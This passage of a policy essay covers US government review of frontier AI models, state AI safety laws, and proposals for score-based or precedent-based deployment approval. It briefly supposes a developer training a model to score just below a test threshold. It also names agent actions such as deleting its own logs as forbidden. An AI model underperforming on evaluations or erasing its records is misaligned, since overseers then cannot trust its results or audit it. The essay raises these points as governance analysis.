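Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing power to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The ban covered "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone and restored them on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the ban was apparently prompted by a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The article criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

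On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products. The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The administration finished its framework for testing models by the order's deadline in early August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed very little. In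 November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

### Approval without a public rule

The government has serious reasons for wanting early access. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI as aims. A model that can find flaws in hospital software helps whoever gets it first, and a month's head start would let defenders repair some of those flaws. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might need such help. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

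There is also a good argument for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding everything else. The government could still publish which kinds of model it reviews, who decides, how long a review lasts and what a company can do if it disagrees, just as an examination board publishes its syllabus, pass mark and appeals process but keeps the questions secret until the day of the exam.

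Without public rules, a developer cannot prepare for the review or show that officials applied the rules wrongly. The two Anthropic models were unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 12, but without a public standard, outsiders cannot tell what changed in either case. Kaplow's defence of settling a standard's content after the fact depends on someone eventually announcing that content, so that the next company can learn from the decision. When an approval is secret, only the company that received it can learn from it.

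Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials granting early access to only one political party before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested release its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a milder unfairness already exists, because large companies have read the framework and most open-source developers have not.

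The framework may also miss some of the risk because it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If an open model matched Mythos' hacking ability, the review would not apply to it. Outsiders have less evidence for judging such gaps because the administration reportedly told the federal body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026).

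### What the state laws require

State laws are public but leave the release decision to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report incidents, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

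None of the three sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. SB 53 comes closest, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. It requires developers to define their own capability thresholds and describe them in their frameworks.

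California's law still adds something to a voluntary policy, because a developer that publishes a safeguard and then skips it now breaks the law, whereas before it risked only embarrassment. The drawback is that a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A developer that promises to block 99.5 percent of dangerous questions can be shown to have failed if it blocks 99.2 percent, while one that promises "robust protections" probably can't. Illinois's auditors will face the same problem if they can check a developer only against its own written commitments.

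### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, also proposed federal legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

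Only the waiting period could work as a simple rule, since anyone with access to the company's records could count the days. But a law would still have to define "much stronger", and the power to block training requires a threshold for "risky" that no developer's framework yet provides.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping its regulation for its own benefit, typically by supporting rules that only established companies can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic sells frontier models, and resident evaluators would be less of a burden to a company with hundreds of safety staff than to a start-up.

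However, Congress could limit that advantage by exempting smaller companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold, or by applying the duties only to models above a stated level of capability. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends sparing small developers unnecessary compliance work. The charge also applies to the present federal arrangement, in which the largest companies have seen the rules and many of their smaller competitors have not. A published statute would at least let those competitors read the requirements and object to any that served only to keep them out.

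## Proposals for computed permits and for precedents

Amodei's proposed law would let the government block risky training, but an official would still have to decide what counts as risky. Researchers have suggested two ways to make such decisions depend less on who makes them. Some want to compute permission from scores, so that anyone with the same evidence gets the same answer. Others want decision-makers to compare each new system with earlier ones and publish their reasons, much as courts do.

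### A licence that software can read

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, the engineer Daniel Djan Saparning proposes a score that would work like an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. It would cover a single deployment, which the applicant describes in six parts: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of overriding or stopping it, and its intended use. If the benefits office got a licence for its tool to rank files and later let the tool suspend payments, the licence would no longer cover it because its actions would have changed.

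The deployment then receives a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions. The scores below are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (*R*) | Probability and severity of harm | 90 |
| Alignment (*A*) | Fit with intended goals, professional norms and regulation | 85 |
| Externality (*E*) | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination and lost jobs | 88 |
| Control (*C*) | Reliability of human override and shutdown | 55 |
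| Auditability (*T*) | Completeness of logs and data records | 92 |

The default rule is to approve the deployment if

min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ τ

where τ stands for the thresholds that a jurisdiction sets for a field such as health care or finance. Every score must reach its own threshold. Saparning also describes a third outcome, approval with conditions such as extra logging or a human veto, but the formula returns only approval or denial.

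Before any scoring, software checks the evidence bundle, which contains test reports, data records, monitoring plans and legal declarations. If a required item is missing, the application fails or goes to a person. Each document has a digital fingerprint, so later edits can be detected. A successful applicant gets a signed certificate stating the permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date. The certificate can lapse early after a serious incident, a change to the system, the discovery of faulty evidence or a change in the thresholds. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

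### An average of 82 and a minimum of 55

The five scores in the table average 82, so the system passes a compensatory rule that requires an average of 70. It fails a non-compensatory rule that requires 70 on every dimension, because Control is only 55. The average is a weak safeguard here because it would still be 71 if Control fell to zero. Under the compensatory rule, the system would still be licensed even though nobody could override it or shut it down.

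The minimum rule also gives a good system more chances to fail by mistake. If a system deserves to pass on all five dimensions, but each test has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly scoring it below the threshold, it will fail about 41 percent of the time. Where safety is at stake, Saparning also requires the lower end of each score's margin of error to exceed the threshold. A Control score of 74, give or take 6, would then fail a threshold of 70 because its lower end is 68. That seems right for a system that could kill someone, and it gives the applicant a reason to test more thoroughly and narrow the margin.

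Saparning would allow weighted totals for low-risk administrative systems. The benefits tool is administrative, and its vendor would surely call it low-risk. Whoever accepted or rejected that description would in effect decide whether the tool passed with 82 or failed with 55.

### Where the numbers would come from

Saparning leaves the thresholds to regulators and suggests no values or method for choosing them. The paper links legal duties to dimensions, for example the EU's human oversight duty to Control. But the AI Act sets no minimum success rate for oversight, so it wouldn't help a regulator choose between 60 and 80. A regulator could instead score many systems already in use and check whether those with low scores had caused more harm. Yu and colleagues found the fault in their own formula with this kind of check.

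It is also unclear whether a higher score means more harm or less. Saparning defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and Externality as the size of the effects on third parties. Higher scores should therefore mean more harm, yet the formula approves systems with high scores. Read literally, it would approve the system in the table because it is dangerous and refuse a safer one with a Risk score of 10. Higher scores are probably meant to indicate less harm, since a later passage has a system losing its licence when its Risk score falls below the threshold, but the paper never says so. Defining both scores as 100 minus the harm would fix the problem, and a rule meant for computers to apply should include that step.

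Third-party harm is hard to put on such a scale in either direction. Externality covers discrimination, lost jobs, and social and geopolitical effects. An assessor can measure some of these separately, such as how often a tool wrongly flags people born abroad, but no measurement shows how many lost jobs are as bad as a given amount of discrimination. Suppose the benefits tool scored 40 for discrimination, 95 for jobs and 90 for other effects. If the assessor averaged them, Externality would score 75 and pass the threshold of 70. The minimum rule would still look non-compensatory, even though the good jobs score had offset the poor discrimination score within Externality.

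Saparning assumes that companies will cheat, which is realistic. But its digital fingerprints only show whether a document has changed since the company submitted it, so they can't reveal that an audit was fake from the start. An independent tester would still have to check the contents, and would need protection from commercial pressure. Saparning notes with some enthusiasm that whoever runs the scoring system would have a lasting advantage over competitors and could charge for an indispensable certificate. That is probably a reason for a government to run the system itself.

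### A score with five possible answers

A yes-or-no licence is of limited use for a system that its developer is still repairing. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) proposes five states instead: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked. The score behind them is a weighted average of four results: how much the results of different fairness measures differ for the system, the gaps between groups in false alarms and in missed cases, and how quickly the difference between the fairness measures changes as the system's cut-off moves. Alsayed subtracts each from 1, so a higher score is better.

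Alsayed tested the scheme on a face-recognition model and two attempts to make it fairer, using FairFace, a set of face images.

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in false alarms | Gap in missed cases | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 30 points | 69 points | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced training batches | 80% | 21 points | 42 points | 0.71 | Restricted |
| More weight on difficult images | 75% | 30 points | 70 points | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

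The third version was less accurate than the original and its gaps were no smaller, but it moved to a milder state. Its fairness measures disagreed slightly less and were slightly more stable, which raised the average. Alsayed chose the weights by judgement and doesn't report them. Equal weights would give scores of 0.48, 0.67 and 0.50, and no fixed set of positive weights produces all three published scores. An outsider therefore can't reproduce the decisions, which removes much of the reason for computing them.

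The test did usefully show that the answer changed with the cut-off, from blocked at 0.20–0.35 to deployable above 0.78. A licence should therefore specify the cut-off as well as the model. Otherwise, an operator could get approval at one setting and run the system at another.

### A boundary that no score can buy back

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) uses both kinds of rule in sequence. The first stage excludes any use that breaks the law, seriously infringes basic rights, clearly discriminates, or leaves people with no independent way to correct a mistake. A use does not pass if any of these points is unknown. Only the remaining options go to a second stage, which can weigh performance, errors by group, cost and other criteria against each other. The benefits office could then compare the tool with its investigators' present method, whereas Saparning's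 rule could refuse the tool even if it was better than that method.

The first stage still depends on how someone interprets "clearly discriminates", and the two officials in the benefits office would interpret it differently. The idea works better for single actions, which Ahn's forbidden boundary also covers. Ahn named it after the forbidden tree in Genesis, as an analogy for freedom within stated limits. An AI agent might be free to do its work but never to move money without authorisation, delete its own logs or finalise a medical decision without a clinician. Separate software, outside the agent's control, would check each action and allow, hold or deny it. For the benefits tool, the software could hold any order to stop a payment until an investigator had signed the file, but it could not verify that she had read it.

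Ahn is also more careful than Saparning about stopping a system. Saparning would automatically suspend a certificate when a score fell below its threshold, but a medical device that shuts down suddenly may endanger the patient. Ahn would block the dangerous action and switch to a backup that engineers had already tested.

None of the three papers reports a trial on a live deployment. Saparning proposes an adoption schedule that starts with insurers in 2026 and 2027, Alsayed used face images, and Ahn states that no working version exists.

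### Casuistry and common-law precedent

By the 14th century, lawyers and theologians were deciding hard questions by comparing cases. In this method, called casuistry, they started from a case with a clear answer and considered whether the circumstances of a new case differed in a way that mattered. Casuistry later got a bad name because a clever arguer could use it to excuse almost anything. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s, both had worked with a US commission on research ethics whose members often agreed about what to do in a case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. If that holds for AI, the two officials might agree on decisions about many tools without agreeing on what fairness means.

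Common-law courts add an obligation to follow earlier decisions, sometimes even when the judge disagrees with them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a judge starts with the written law, looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the new facts. If the earlier cases support more than one answer, the judge chooses one on grounds such as justice or policy, then gives reasons that later judges can use.

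### How a committee would use two earlier cases

Suppose a city committee has to decide on the benefits tool and has two earlier decisions on file, both invented here.

| | Approved earlier | Refused earlier | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick housing-grant forms to check | Pick childcare claims to investigate | Pick benefit applications to investigate |
| Effect of a wrong flag | A phone call | Payments stop | Payments stop for six weeks |
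| Wrongful-flag rate for people born abroad, divided by the rate for others | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.85 |
| Wrongful flags compared with staff alone | Fewer | More | Fewer |

The committee's published reasons explain why it approved one tool and refused another, but the ratio doesn't, because it is nearly the same for all three. The committee approved the housing tool because a mistake only meant that the applicant had to make a phone call. It refused the childcare tool because the harm was serious and would fall far more on people born abroad. The new tool also causes serious harm and spreads it unequally, so the committee should refuse it too.

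The vendor argues that the childcare tool increased the number of wrongful flags, while this one reduces it from 350 to 300. That difference is real, but it doesn't address the reason for the refusal, which was who bore the harm, not how many people did. The vendor would have a better case if the office kept paying people during investigations. A mistake would then do much less damage, and the tool would be closer to the one the committee approved. The committee could approve it on that condition and publish the decision as a third precedent.

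The committee could not have reasoned this way if the childcare file had contained only the word "refused", because it would not have known whether its predecessors objected to the unequal burden, the total number of mistakes or the price.

### Collections of AI cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal to build a collection of AI cases that could serve as precedents. The researchers collected 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot about the law, and ran workshops in which 20 legal experts identified the facts that would change the right response. A language model then wrote variants of each question by altering those facts, and members of the public would judge which responses were appropriate. This is a sensible way to build a collection, but its cases concern single answers and do not help anyone decide whether to approve a system.

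Collections about whole systems have a different gap. Knight, McGrath and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 repositories of AI cases and found that most record harms but include little about the ethical concepts involved. Four had no fields for ethical concepts or impacts. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems, all in active use, and diagrammed how people oversee each one. A committee that relied on such a collection would find an approved system to compare with almost any proposal, but it would have no refused systems to consult.

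Refusals are hard to collect because an institution that rejects a tool has little reason to announce it, and the vendor would rather it didn't. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI projects, drew on a public repository, but many of its entries concern systems that had already been deployed. The researchers had to survey practitioners to learn more about projects that ended before deployment. Few institutions have produced the kind of document a committee would need, such as Amsterdam's record of why it dropped Smart Check.

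Some institutions in other fields already reason from precedent. Engineers in the United States have a Board of Ethical Review whose decisions serve as precedents. Rauch's *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* describes software in development that would combine these decisions with the profession's code of ethics. In PRIM&R's *As the case may be…*, a member of a research oversight committee describes comparing new cases with the committee's own past ones. In medicine, *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) calls for a worldwide open collection of real and fictional scenarios, run by a neutral consortium. That collection would test how AI agents reason about ethics, so it too would not cover the decision to approve them.

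### Whether precedents improve decisions

Chen and Zhang (2023) report the best test of precedents on people in *Case Law Grounding*. They recruited 95 people from three Reddit communities and two groups of survey participants to moderate comments or rate how toxic posts were. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw up to 15 similar past cases and marked which ones applied, and those cases determined the decision. In four of the five groups, using precedents raised the share of decisions that matched the group's own recorded judgement by 16 to 23 percentage points.

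In those four groups, precedents improved accuracy only when they were binding. Participants also made their own decisions after reading the same past cases, and these were no more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. In the fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, binding precedents brought no clear improvement, but letting participants read the cases and decide for themselves raised accuracy by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguity, so there may be less for precedents to clarify.

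This does not directly test whether assessors agree more often, but they very likely do. If two people each make the right yes-or-no decision 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree in 52 percent of cases. At 80 percent accuracy, they agree in 68 percent. But two assessors can also agree because they are following the same bad precedent. Moderators also have thousands of similar comments to draw on, while a city may approve three AI tools a year.

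The evidence on language models is more worrying. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide close calls on refund, warranty and similar claims. In one, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund three times in six. It never approved the refund when it was also shown three similar but weaker claims marked as denied, and it always did when the researchers relabelled those same claims as approved.

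Across 65 requests, changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the recorded outcomes, but the cases still affected them. When a search tool supplied similar cases with correct outcomes, the two models' agreement with human judges was 20 and 15 points lower, respectively, than with no cases. They seem to have compared the request with the earlier cases, so a borderline claim looked weak next to a strong one.

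These were near-copies of consumer claims, chosen because they were hard for DeepSeek, so the effects may be larger or smaller for AI approvals. Even so, a committee that asks an AI assistant to find relevant precedents should form its own view first and check that the recorded outcomes are right.

### Few cases, changing systems and old mistakes

A new committee has almost no precedents, but it can borrow decisions from other cities or write hypothetical cases, as Feng and colleagues and the research oversight committee do. Hypothetical cases help find disagreements early, but they carry less authority than real decisions because nobody has had to face the vendor or the applicants afterwards.

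AI also changes faster than most things courts deal with. Whether a decision about a 2023 model still applies to one from 2026 depends on the reason for the decision. If the committee refused a tool because it missed too many errors, a better model could make the precedent obsolete within a year. But a refusal because people lost their income before anyone had established the facts would apply just as well to a newer model.

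The most serious problem is that a system built to follow past decisions also repeats past mistakes. *Case as Judge* (2026) shows one way to limit this problem in content moderation. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds, and moderators now audit samples before adding new cases. When the policy changes, a search finds the cases that may be affected, and moderators update the labels and reasons for those cases and record each change. A past case counts only if it is similar enough to the new one.

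A committee on AI systems could do the same, but it shouldn't quietly rewrite old decisions. Courts can overrule a precedent and explain why, which lets people who relied on it see what has changed. Chen and Zhang's method also partly addresses the old complaint about casuistry, that a clever arguer can always find a difference between cases. Participants had to mark which past cases applied, so a reader could see where two participants disagreed. A committee that had to explain in writing why each similar case did or did not apply would find it harder to favour a tool it liked.

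Precedents could eventually supply the thresholds that Saparning leaves blank. Suppose the committee has considered two tools whose mistakes stop people's payments, approving one with a wrongful-flag ratio of 1.1 and refusing one with a ratio of 1.85. The limit for such tools lies between those ratios, and a decision on a tool at 1.4 would narrow the range. After a dozen decisions, the committee might be able to state the limit as a number, with published reasons that applicants and vendors could challenge.
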